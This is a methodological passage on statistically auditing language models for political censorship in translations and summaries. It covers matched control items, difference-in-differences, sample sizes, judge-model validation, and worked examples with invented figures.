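The distilled DeepSeek model stands out because nearly half of its refusals remained. The even higher figure for Llama 3.1 8B, 26.7%, is close to meaningless because it excludes the 87% of replies to the rewritten prompts that were failures.

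More seriously, the rewriting changes two things at once. It removes the political demand, but it also turns a request to do something into a question about whether the model can do it. A model may say it can answer questions about Tibet but refuse when asked one. The rewritten prompt is also still political, because it keeps the topic. Yadav and colleagues also tried erasing the idea of politics from the internal calculations of two small models. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, which suggests that politics had a large effect on that model's refusals.

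For an audit of translation or summarization, it makes more sense to keep the task the same and change the subject. An auditor can rewrite a news report about police breaking up a protest in Hong Kong so that the protest takes place in Lyon, keeping the same length, structure and number of facts. If the model leaves more out of the Hong Kong version, a difference in task can't be the reason.

### Difference in differences

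With two models and two kinds of item, an auditor has four averages. The difference in differences combines them:

D = (audited model on sensitive items − audited model on control items) − (comparison model on sensitive items − comparison model on control items)

The example below uses invented numbers for coverage, the share of facts in a source text that also appear in its translation or summary.

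| | Sensitive items | Control items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 62% | 80% | −18 points |
| Comparison model | 76% | 82% | −6 points |

D is −18 − (−6), or −12 points. The comparison model also does worse on the sensitive texts, which suggests they are somewhat harder, but the audited model's score drops by 12 points more. Comparing the two models on sensitive texts alone would show a gap of 14 points, but 2 of those points come from the audited model being slightly weaker on all texts. If the measure is a refusal rate, a positive D indicates possible censorship.

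The calculation assumes that, without censorship, both models would lose the same amount on the sensitive items. This could easily be false. If the sensitive texts are full of Uyghur names and the audited model was trained on few of them, it may drop more facts for non-political reasons. One check is to add harmless texts of the same difficulty, such as articles about Uyghur music, and calculate D for those against the ordinary controls. D should be close to zero.

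The comparison model may also be sensitive to the subject, which would make D smaller. In Liu and colleagues' table of matched requests, the Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 points higher for requests about China than for requests about a foreign democracy. The gap for the American models was 23 points, so the difference in differences is about 39 points, which is still very large.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a difference in differences, which proved unreliable. They compared harmful political requests, such as ones about rigging an election, with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but this difference fell to −0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini, two of the four American models. They also tried all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight models "Chinese". About a quarter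 produced a result at least as large as the real one, so the 18.4 points could easily be due to chance. The design was also weaker than the one with the swapped city names, because these requests were matched in severity only on average, not one by one.

Any claim about "Chinese models" in general is limited by the number of models tested. Thousands of outputs from eight models are still evidence about only eight models. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, standard methods for grouped data need about 50 groups (here, models) to work properly. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. An auditor studying one particular model doesn't have this problem.

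### How many outputs

Suppose 19% of the programs a model writes for neutral clients have a security flaw, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 27% for politically sensitive clients. A standard formula gives the number of independent outputs needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The required sample is 7.84 × (0.154 + 0.197) ÷ 0.0064, or about 430 outputs per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many outputs. Chandrahas's library does this calculation automatically.

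A difference in differences needs more outputs, because each of the four averages adds noise. If the comparison model has a flaw rate of 19% for both kinds of client, detecting the same 8 points takes about 810 outputs in each of the four groups, or more than 3,200 in all. Giving both models the same items reduces the number needed. Models tend to do badly on the same items, and Miller shows that analyzing the differences item by item removes this shared variation. In an example where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a third.

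The outputs need to be independent. Running 43 prompts ten times each produces 430 outputs, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of outputs by the design effect, which *GYROval* gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for ten runs is 5.5, so the 430 outputs are equivalent to only about 78 independent ones. Doubling the runs to 20 per prompt raises this to only about 82.

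Writing more prompts is therefore usually better than rerunning the same ones, though a few repeats still help. In one of Miller's examples, going from one run per question to two cuts the variance of the average by a third, and going from one to four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Twenty runs make sense for measuring how often a model refuses one specific text.

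Items can also resemble each other because they come from the same article or are translations of one another. Miller examined a mathematics test with the same questions in many languages. Treating every version as independent made the margin of error look about half its true size. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the margin looked a third of its true size.

Small samples can reverse a result. With eight of Frank's matched pairs, the refusal rate of Baidu's ERNIE seemed to be 50 points higher on the Western questions than on the Chinese ones. With 32 pairs, it was 74 points higher on the Chinese ones.

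### Testing many topics

If an auditor tests 20 topics separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even when the model censors nothing. An auditor who reports only the most striking topic would therefore often be reporting a false alarm.

Chandrahas's library includes two common corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It sorts the topics by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With 20 topics, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025. The next must be below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the flagged topics. Benjamini-Hochberg is good enough for choosing which topics to examine further, but a public accusation about a named topic should rely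 on Holm's method.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas reanalyzed a published ranking of nine models on a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were no longer significant.

Automatic topic discovery creates a similar problem. The program by Rager and colleagues keeps a topic if the model declines at least three of six requests, so some topics are selected by chance. If the auditor reuses those six answers to estimate refusal rates, the rates for these topics will be too high. New prompts on the same topics give an unbiased estimate.

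### Checking the judge

Few auditors can afford to pay people to read thousands of outputs, so most use a judge model. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku both flagged more political evasion than Frank's human reader, who found it in 16% of answers. Haiku flagged 32% and Gemini 45%. The judges agreed well on answers about Tiananmen but often disagreed on answers about the Uyghurs.

To validate a judge, the auditor draws a random sample of outputs that includes every model, language and kind of item. At least two people then score them without knowing which model wrote each output or what the judge decided. Liu and colleagues did this with 480 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.89 between the two people, and 0.94 between the human scores and the combined verdict of two AI reviewers.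 This agreement is excellent, but it concerned whether a model had refused, which is fairly easy to see. Their Chinese results, including the 23% of deflections, still rested on preliminary AI scoring.

Subtler categories are hard for people to score too. When two people scored 128 Chinese answers for Frank, their agreement (kappa) was 1.0 for refusal, 0.79 for propaganda and 0.40 for evasion. If people can't agree on what evasion is, a judge model's score for it means little. The auditor should then ask a more concrete question, such as whether the summary mentions the number of people detained.

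Checking one AI judge against others doesn't show that it is accurate, because they may all miss the same errors. Yadav and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their judge after comparing it with the majority vote of three models, one of which was GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o was also one of the models they were testing, so it scored its own answers.

A judge's mistakes do the most damage when they are more common for one model than for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a judge by two numbers. For an audit, sensitivity is the share of truly distorted outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of faithful outputs that it passes. The share of outputs the judge flags is then:

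flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose two models each distort 20% of their summaries, and the judge catches 90% of the distortions from both. But it also wrongly flags 5% of the comparison model's faithful summaries and 15% of the audited model's, perhaps because the audited model's English is stiffer. The judge will then flag 22% of the comparison model's summaries and 30% of the audited model's. The 8-point gap could be mistaken for censorship, although both models distort summaries equally often.

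Solving the formula for the true share corrects the error:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 20% for both models when each model's own error rates are used. It gives 20% and 29% when the comparison model's error rates are used for both, so the false gap grows. Fiedler found a real case with biology questions, where sharing error rates between two models reversed which one seemed more accurate. The auditor therefore needs separate human scores for each model, and for sensitive and control items within each, because a judge may be harsher on political texts. The human sample is also limited, so the margin of error should reflect uncertainty in both that sample and the main test, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

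A judge model may also share the censorship it is supposed to detect. If it was trained on the same state media as the audited model, it may treat official terms as neutral and pass a summary that uses them. It may also refuse to judge. Frank tried 20 models as judges, and some would not classify answers on subjects sensitive in China. Refusals varied between model versions from the same developer.

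Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to classify the study's requests without carrying them out. Three always complied and were usually right. ByteDance's Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, and every refusal concerned organizing political activity in China. An auditor who used Doubao as a judge and dropped the missing scores would lose the items that matter most and make the audited model look less censored than it is.

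A judge model from a third developer is safer, and two from different countries are better still. People should read the cases where the two judges disagree and a random sample of those where they agree, since both may have missed the same omission. The judges and human raters also need the source text, because some omissions can't be detected from the output alone.

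## Auditing translations

Translation is the easiest non-chat task to audit because an auditor can check the output against the source. Much of the method comes from two studies of older kinds of censorship rather than from audits of language models. One study examined filters in online translation services, and the other examined cuts in printed books.

### Filters in translation services

In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Ruo, Knockel and Reichert examined five translation services available in China: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. They found 11,634 different censorship rules, according to Lantern, which publishes summaries of censorship research.

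The rules are keywords and combinations of keywords, which is the form that trigger isolation produces. Knockel had already used that technique in Citizen Lab's study of search platforms. On a search platform the tester looks for an empty results page, and with a translation service the tester looks for text missing from the translation.

A service can scan the text that the user enters, the translation it produces, or both.

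| Service | Scans the input | Scans the translation | Notifies the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bing | Yes | No | No |
| Baidu | Yes | Yes, with the same rules | No |
| Tencent | Yes | Yes, with the same rules | No |
| Youdao | Yes | Yes, with different rules | No |

Most of the rules were in Chinese, so the direction of translation made a big difference. An English sentence about Tiananmen contains no Chinese keywords, so Alibaba and Bing often let it through. Baidu also checked the Chinese translation, where it could find the banned words. A test that only translated into Chinese would therefore make Alibaba and Bing look less censored than they were.

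The services also differed in how much they removed. Rest of World reported in 2024 that when a text mentioned Xi Jinping, Bing returned nothing, while Chinese competitors dropped the sentences that named him and translated the rest. Lantern lists 15 ways of writing Xi's name, including nicknames and misspellings, that also made Tencent withhold the whole translation. Withholding everything is more severe, but users notice it, whereas deleting single sentences leaves a fluent text with no sign that anything is missing.

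The researchers also examined a random sample of 286 rules. Only one targeted erotic content, and the vast majority concerned subjects such as dissidents, Party leaders, Tiananmen and Falun Gong, so the filters are hard to defend as a general decency measure. The total of 11,634 rules is less informative because at least 9,414 came from Youdao. Some of those were nonsense strings that no person would write, which suggests that Youdao was also using a machine-learning classifier.

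A downloaded model doesn't include these filters, but it could learn to leave out the same sentences, and the user would be just as unaware of it.

### Missing passages in printed books

Chinese publishers often cut foreign books without telling readers, and sometimes without telling the author. Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr (2023), in *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?*, wrote a program to find such cuts. It works as follows:

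1. Google Translate turns the Chinese edition back into English.
2. The program splits both English texts into paragraphs. A language-processing model converts each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program calculates how similar each original paragraph is to each back-translated one.
4. It chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity and rejects any pair below a set threshold.
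5. It does the same for the sentences inside each pair of paragraphs. It marks a sentence with no partner as a possible cut, and a sentence with a poor match as a possible alteration.
6. A person checks the marked sentences.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

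The one-to-one pairing is important for detecting omissions. Suppose a book has two similar sentences about arrests and the translation keeps only one. If each original sentence were paired with its closest match, both would be paired with the remaining one and nothing would seem to be missing. One-to-one pairing leaves one of the original sentences unpaired.

Streisand and colleagues tried the program on one chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. The Chinese edition omitted 5 paragraphs and 31 sentences, counting those in the omitted paragraphs. Fourteen of the sentences were about Gao Xingjian, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2000, six were about the Cultural Revolution and four were about the Tiananmen massacre. The publisher also cut a sentence about book censorship. The number of distinct sentences may be a little lower than 31, because the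 team counted a sentence once for each topic it covered.

The program is known to raise false alarms when a translator splits one sentence into two. If "Wear whatever you want, don't wait until you are my age" becomes two sentences, the program pairs the first with the whole original sentence and treats the second as unmatched. The proposed fix is to join an unmatched sentence to its neighbor and see whether the similarity rises.

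Missed alterations are a bigger worry. The study reports only one altered word in the chapter and doesn't estimate how many changes the program failed to mark. Published translations do soften texts in ways that sentence matching handles badly. *Translating Control* (Grandbois, 2025) gives an example from Henry Kissinger's *On China*, which says that students in 1989 were frustrated with corruption, inflation, press restrictions, university conditions and the Party elders who still ruled informally. In the Chinese edition, the students "express their dissatisfaction". The sentence is still there, so a program that looks for missing sentences would not report a cut.

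### A procedure for an open-weight model

The test passages should be matched pairs of sensitive and control items. News reports and human rights reports work well because they contain many checkable details. An auditor will probably have to assemble the set. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), a collection of reporting on the war in Ukraine, found no ready-made benchmark for translating war coverage from Chinese into English.

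The instruction should be plain, name the target language and stay the same for every passage. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) used about the simplest prompt possible: the source language's name, the text, and the target language's name. Asking for a "faithful" or "uncensored" translation could change the behavior the auditor wants to measure.

Each model should translate both from English into Chinese and from Chinese into English. A model that has learned official phrasing from Chinese state media may use it only when writing Chinese, or it may have learned the English phrasing of state media as well. The direction also affects who is misled. An omission in a translation into Chinese misleads Chinese readers about foreign reporting, and one in a translation into English can mislead foreign journalists or analysts about China.

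Next, the auditor aligns the sentences of each source and translation. Tools that build translation datasets can do this, but their usual settings are wrong for an audit. Lerner and Yvon aligned speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages with the program Bertalign. They kept a sentence only if it matched exactly one sentence in each other language with a similarity of at least 0.8, which removed about 76% of the data. This filter is sensible for collecting clean examples, but in an audit it would discard the sentences that the model had dropped or rewritten. The auditor should keep every unmatched and low-scoring sentence and allow two sentences to match one.

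Auditors should look for unmatched sentences in both the source and the translation. An unmatched source sentence may have been omitted, and the model may have added any unmatched sentence in the translation, such as a line stating the government's position.

A second system then translates the output back into the source language. This lets an auditor who reads only one of the languages see roughly what the model wrote, and it makes automatic checks of details easier. Alignment can be done without back-translation, since some embedding models can compare sentences across languages. The second system must be independent of the audited model. It also shouldn't be one of the filtered services described above, which could delete a sentence that the audited model had translated correctly. If the second system is a language model, it can fill in details of a famous event from its training data,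 even when the translation had lost them. It helps to test the second system first on a few good human translations and a few deliberately softened ones.

Sentence similarity won't catch small but important changes, so the auditor also checks four kinds of detail:

- names of people, organizations and places
- dates
- numbers, such as deaths or arrests
- agents, meaning the people or institutions that carry out an action

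A program can do much of this, but it has to account for some conventions. Large numbers in Chinese are grouped by ten thousands, so "1.2 million" becomes "120万". Texts from Taiwan may give 1989 as year 78 of the Republic. The name of the Uyghur scholar Ilham Tohti may come back from Chinese as "Yilihamu Tuheti". A program that only searched for the original strings would report all of these as losses.

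Finally, at least two bilingual readers compare the flagged sentences with the source, without knowing which model translated them. For the war news collection, two native Mandarin speakers independently scored machine translations of ten articles from Xinhua, China's state news agency, from 1 to 5 for fidelity and fluency. Those scores were enough to choose a translation system, but they are too vague for a censorship audit, because a 4 for fidelity could reflect either an awkward phrase or the omission of an army. Readers should answer narrower questions, such as "Does the translation include who fired?"

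The readers should also check some sentences that the program did not flag. Suppose it flags 150 of 2,000 sentences and the readers confirm 60 as distorted. They then read 200 of the other 1,850 and find 4 more distortions, or 2%. That implies about 37 distortions among the unflagged sentences, so the program caught only 60 of about 97.

A language model can help screen translations for omissions. Streisand and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage and its shortened Chinese translation, and it correctly identified what was missing. When they supplied a complete translation, it found nothing missing. They tested only one passage, once in each condition. The prompt also asked for a 500-word case study, in which ChatGPT suggested that the omissions might be due to Chinese censorship or a wish to make the text more concise. It is better to ask a model only what is missing, since it can't determine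 why.

### One sentence, worked through

In an invented example, an English news report about a town in Tibet contains the sentence "On the evening of 12 May, soldiers shot protesters outside the town hall, killing four." The audited model translates it into Chinese, and the second system translates the Chinese back into English as "On the evening of 12 May, an incident occurred outside the town hall, leaving four people dead."

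| Detail | Source | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Evening of 12 May | Evening of 12 May | Kept |
| Place | Outside the town hall | Outside the town hall | Kept |
| Number | Four killed | Four dead | Kept |
| Agent | Soldiers | None | Lost |
| Action | Shot | Occurred | Softened |
| People affected | Protesters | People | Softened |

The alignment program would pair these sentences and report no cut. Their similarity might also be above the threshold, since half of the details match. Checking names, dates and numbers would find nothing wrong either. Only the check for agents flags the sentence, and the agent is the most important detail here, because without it the reader doesn't learn that the army killed anyone.

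A bilingual reader then checks the Chinese. If it contains the words for "soldiers" and "opened fire", the second system caused the loss, but if it contains 发生了一起事件 ("an incident occurred"), the audited model caused it.

One output could still be a fluke, so the auditor repeats the translation and runs a control version in which the town is in Peru. Suppose the audited model leaves out the soldiers in 9 of 20 runs for Tibet and 1 of 20 for Peru, while a comparison model leaves them out in 2 of 20 and 1 of 20. The gaps are 40 and 5 percentage points, so the difference in differences is 35 points. That would be strong evidence about this sentence, but the auditor would need to test many more passages before making a claim about the model.

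Softening also comes in degrees. "Protesters were shot" omits the soldiers, while "Shots were fired" omits both the soldiers and the victims. Counting the omitted details is more informative than marking each sentence as censored or not, and readers will probably agree with one another more often.

The same wording can be correct in translations from Chinese. If a Chinese source uses the word 事件, "incident" is a faithful translation, even when the event was a massacre. Critics of the Chinese government also use the term "June Fourth incident". A model that changed this to "massacre" would add something the author didn't write.

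### Where the audit goes wrong

Truncation is the simplest cause of false alarms. Models have a limit on output length, and some use up part of it on written reasoning before the translation starts. If the sensitive paragraph comes last, an ordinary cutoff looks like censorship. The software running the model usually records whether the output stopped at the limit. The auditor can also move the sensitive paragraph to the beginning or middle of the text. If the translation still skips that paragraph but includes the text after it, length isn't the cause.

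The comparison model's safety settings can cause it to omit text. *LLMs for Translation* (2025), a study of historical texts in Ottoman Turkish, notes that users can change these settings when they call Google's Gemini through the API. A strict setting might block a description of a killing regardless of who did it. This would make the audited model look better by comparison, so the auditor should record the settings and count such blocks separately.

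Weak ability is a more serious problem, especially in Uyghur and Tibetan, which have far less training text. Much of what an auditor would want to translate from these languages is also politically sensitive. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) reports that even in ordinary translation, language models commonly omit words while keeping the core content. An auditor can add harmless Uyghur articles as controls, and can also translate a Uyghur passage about detentions into both English and Chinese. If the English version is complete but the Chinese one omits the detentions, the model clearly understood the passage.

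Sometimes a model translates too poorly for the comparison to mean anything. If it can't translate a Tibetan weather report, its failures on sensitive Tibetan passages are little evidence of censorship. Lerner and Yvon dropped two small Llama 3.2 models because they scored below 10 out of 100 on BLEU for most language pairs. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. An auditor should set a similar minimum score on the control passages in advance.

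Legitimate paraphrase causes many smaller false alarms, because translators merge sentences, replace names with pronouns and drop repetitions. Even a real loss of meaning can be unintentional. In the film *Bohemian Rhapsody*, a bandmate tells Freddie Mercury that he is in a rock band, "not the Village People", a group associated with gay culture. The Chinese subtitles refer to a group of people from a village. The film's release in China involved censorship of queer content, but Grandbois notes that the translator of this line may have missed the joke. Control passages are the best protection against such false alarms, since a model that paraphrases freely should do so there too.

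Auditors need to write down a rule for disputed place names in advance. The usual Chinese word for Tibet is 西藏, so a model that translates "Tibet" this way has made no political choice. A model translating 西藏 into English does have to choose, between "Tibet" and "Xizang", the name that the Chinese government now prefers. It makes sense to count such choices as terminology, separately from factual losses. Translating "Taiwan" as "Taiwan, China" is different because it adds a claim that isn't in the source.

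The language of the prompt can also affect which side a model favors. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models tended to support the territorial claims of the country whose language the user wrote in. If a place name changes between the Chinese and English versions, the change may therefore reflect this general tendency rather than Chinese censorship. Testing place names from a dispute that doesn't involve China would help distinguish the two.

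### Tests of current models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a count of what Qwen, DeepSeek, Tencent's Hunyuan or any other open-weight model omits or softens when translating politically sensitive texts. Several closely related studies measure something else.

Two of them concern general quality. The vendor OwnYourAI summarizes a study in which DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5 and two OpenAI models translated political texts between Chinese and English. One of the OpenAI models did best, and all four did better from Chinese into English than the other way. The scores measured overall similarity to a reference translation, so dropping the word "soldiers" from a long article would barely change them. *GenAIese* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o on 3,498 sentences from academic texts, translated from English into Chinese, and DeepSeek scored higher.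 If DeepSeek turns out to omit more from political texts in that direction, poor general ability will be a weak explanation.

Lerner and Yvon tested whether translation quality varies with the speaker's party group. They had five open-weight models translate 2011 European Parliament speeches between all 420 ordered pairs of 21 languages. The models were two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, two of Meta's Llama 3.1 and one of Google's Gemma 3. Translation scores aren't comparable across languages, so the researchers ranked eight party groups within each language pair, gave the worst-translated group 0 points and the best 7, and added up the points. The large mainstream groups of the left and right scored higher than outsider parties.

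This pattern appeared across model families, so it isn't specific to Chinese models. It may not be political either, because outsider politicians could speak in ways that are harder to translate, and the study had no matched speeches to rule this out. Ranking within each language pair is still a good technique for an audit that covers many languages.

The study by Gorovaia and colleagues comes closest to testing current Chinese models. They asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of the user's "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. The Chinese models were DeepSeek v4 Flash, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.7 Plus. The prompts were in 17 languages, and the eight models gave 15,680 responses.

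Models rarely refused. When they switched to a language other than English, Russian was the most common for nearly every model, and no model defaulted to its own developer's language. The Chinese models produced between 35 and 42 combinations of prompt language and output language, compared with 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25 for GPT-5. But Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced 39, so the counts don't divide cleanly by the developer's country.

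Gorovaia and colleagues conclude that Chinese models resolve these conflicts without explanation, while Western ones hedge, but their detailed results fit this poorly. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM-5 were among the models that explained their choice most often, and only Qwen clearly tended not to. The study reports no significance tests, and repeating each prompt ten times at temperature zero adds little independent evidence. It measured which language a model chose but not whether the recipe stayed intact. Its practical lesson is that one loaded word in the instruction can change what a translator model does.

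Other work suggests that the comparison model may have biases of its own. Gorovaia and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Levit and colleagues that found a left-leaning bias in translations from Hebrew into English and a right-leaning one from English into Hebrew, though not consistently across models. Gao and Wang's *A tale of two 'contexts'* compared GPT-4o with human interpreters on Chinese speeches at the United Nations from 2008 to 2023, and found that they differed in their use of pronouns, modal verbs such as "must" and "should", and culturally loaded metaphors. An American model is therefore not a neutral standard for political translation. When a Chinese model's translation differs from it, the American model may be the less faithful one.

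## Auditing summaries and image descriptions

A faithful translation keeps everything in the source, so even one missing sentence is suspicious. But a summary has to leave out most of the source. If a model condenses a 2,000-word report on a protest into 100 words and doesn't mention the arrests, it may have left them out for lack of space. Only a pattern of omissions is evidence of censorship, for example if the model usually mentions arrests at protests in Brazil but omits them for protests in China.

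### Omissions in descriptions of political figures

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns by asking 14 models about 2,371 political figures, including politicians, diplomats, activists and military leaders. The prompt was just "Tell me about" and the person's name, in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% described the wrong person.

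A judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then checked whether each remaining answer linked the person to anything on three lists: international crimes such as genocide and corruption, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the UN's development goals. An answer could describe the person as advancing or harming one of these rights or goals.

Noels and colleagues had no independent list of what each answer should contain, so they relied on agreement among the models. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned a crime or achievement, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as soft censorship. For instance, if 12 of 14 valid descriptions accuse a general of war crimes, the other two count as softly censored.

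| Provider's country | Refusals | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia | High for YandexGPT |
| China | DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about people born in China, but Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely did | High for Wenxiaoyan |
| US | Gemini, with its default safety filters, refused most often about people from the US and other developed countries | High for Claude |
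| France | Mistral refused more than any other Western model except Gemini | Not among the highest |

The refusals suggest that several providers are most restrictive about figures from their own country. The evidence on omissions is much weaker, partly because Noels and colleagues did not control for length, and shorter answers will mention fewer crimes regardless of political bias. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT, which omitted the most, also wrote the shortest answers, averaging between 1,011 and 1,155 tokens (pieces of words), while the other models averaged between 1,687 and 2,884.

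The 80% threshold causes problems too. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, which is too few to say much about Chinese politics. Noels and colleagues warn that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by other models. The threshold can also hide the omissions an auditor would want to find, because at least 12 of the 14 models have to mention a fact before its absence counts. If all three Chinese models leave a fact out, at most 11 can mention it, so the method finds no censorship.

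The models in the test also had to answer without a source text, so a model that had never learned of an accusation couldn't mention it. To audit summaries, the auditor has to supply a source text that contains the facts.

### Giving the model a source text

The auditor starts by listing every fact in the article. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a study of how to extract information that censored models withhold, has useful instructions for this. Each fact should make exactly one claim and make sense on its own. "The government maintained stability" fails because it has no date or place and doesn't identify the government. Those instructions cover only politically sensitive facts, but a summary audit also needs the harmless ones because they show how the model used the space in its summary.

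Next, at least two people mark how important each fact is, before anyone generates a summary. A good standard, which *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives human raters, is whether a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider the point essential. The people marking importance can work from a version of the article set in another country, so that their opinions of China don't affect the marks.

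A language model could do both jobs more cheaply. *FineSurE* (2024), a method for scoring summaries fact by fact, agreed very closely with human judgments when people had written the list of key facts. With machine-written lists, it still did better than other automatic methods. In a censorship audit, however, a model that avoids the subject may leave the sensitive facts off the list, and then nobody will notice when the summary drops them.

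The auditor then sets one length, such as 80 words, for every summary. Summaries don't always match this length, so the auditor should record the actual length and compare only summaries of similar length. Character counts aren't comparable across languages, because Chinese text uses far fewer characters than English to express the same thing.

The final step is to check each fact against the summary. *UniSumEval* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a judge model to rate completeness from 1 to 5, but a single score doesn't reveal which facts are missing. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) instead uses the percentage of key facts that the summary covers, which is what an audit needs. The annotation rules in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, put a fact in the category "not captured" if the summary omits it, contradicts it or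 only gestures at it vaguely. An auditor should keep these outcomes apart by giving each fact one of four scores:

- Kept: the summary states the fact.
- Softened: the summary mentions it only vaguely, such as "an incident" for a shooting.
- Reversed: the summary states the opposite or swaps the people involved.
- Missing: the summary doesn't mention it.

The auditor also needs a separate list of claims that the summary adds. The rules for meeting summaries help here because they require the source to support both a claim's content and its attribution. If the article reports that police called a crowd violent, a summary that simply calls the crowd violent presents one side's claim as fact.

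### Ten facts, worked through

In this invented example, an article describes a protest against a chemical plant in a Chinese city. A matched version sets the same events in Brazil. Two people give each fact a weight from 1 (minor) to 3 (essential), and the audited model summarizes each version in 80 words.

| Fact | Weight | China version | Brazil version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents marched against a planned chemical plant | 3 | Softened ("expressed concerns") | Kept |
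| About 3,000 people took part | 2 | Missing | Kept |
| The march took place on 8 June | 1 | Kept | Missing |
| Police fired tear gas | 3 | Missing | Kept |
| Police detained 40 people | 3 | Missing | Kept |
| Witnesses said police injured two marchers | 2 | Reversed ("marchers injured two officers") | Missing |
| The city says the plant meets safety standards | 2 | Kept | Kept |
| The plant would create 1,200 jobs | 1 | Kept | Missing |
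| The city has suspended the project | 3 | Kept | Kept |
| A similar plant opened nearby in 2015 | 1 | Missing | Missing |

The model kept four facts from the China version and six from the Brazil version. Weighting the facts widens the gap. Out of a total weight of 21, the kept facts add up to 7 in the China version (33%) and 16 in the Brazil version (76%). Giving half credit for the softened fact would raise the China figure only to 40%. The auditor should also report the unweighted figures, because people can disagree about the weights.

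Lack of space is a poor explanation for this pattern. The China summary included the number of jobs and the date, two of the least important facts, but left out the tear gas and the detentions. Both summaries omitted the plant that opened in 2015, but summaries normally drop details like that.

The auditor then generates 20 summaries of each version with the audited model and 20 with a comparison model. Suppose the audited model's average weighted coverage is 41% for China and 75% for Brazil, and the comparison model's is 70% and 74%. The gap is −34 points for the audited model and −4 points for the comparison model, so the difference in differences is −30 points. Next, the auditor repeats the test on many other pairs of articles.

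### Retrieved articles and conflicting articles

In many products, a search system chooses the articles that the model summarizes, so the search can be the source of the censorship. Citizen Lab found that Bing and Baidu limited some searches to approved sources, and even a faithful summary of state media articles will repeat the state's account.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese, with accounts set to New York. All three followed the government's positions on subjects such as China's political system and territorial claims, sometimes word for word. That matters to users, but the answers alone can't show whether the model or the material it received was responsible. The auditor should therefore save the retrieved articles and score the summary against them to test the model, and test the search system separately by checking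 whether it found the independent reports in a known collection.

When several articles disagree, there may be no single list of facts to check a summary against. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) offers one method, which it uses to measure American-style political bias. The researchers gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles in random order, then measured the leaning of the summaries. An unbiased model's output should be about a third left-leaning, a third centrist and a third right-leaning. Small versions of Qwen2.5 produced 44% to 54% left-leaning output, while Llama 3 models leaned moderately to the right.

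An auditor could instead use articles from state media and independent outlets, then check whether the summary attributes each disputed claim to the right source and whether the model treats a similar dispute in another country the same way. These checks make more sense than measuring whether each side gets equal space. If a state news agency reports no deaths and three hospitals report twelve, a summary that gives both accounts equal space isn't neutral. Swapping the outlets' names without changing the texts would show whether the model favors a source because of its name.

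### How thin the evidence on summaries is

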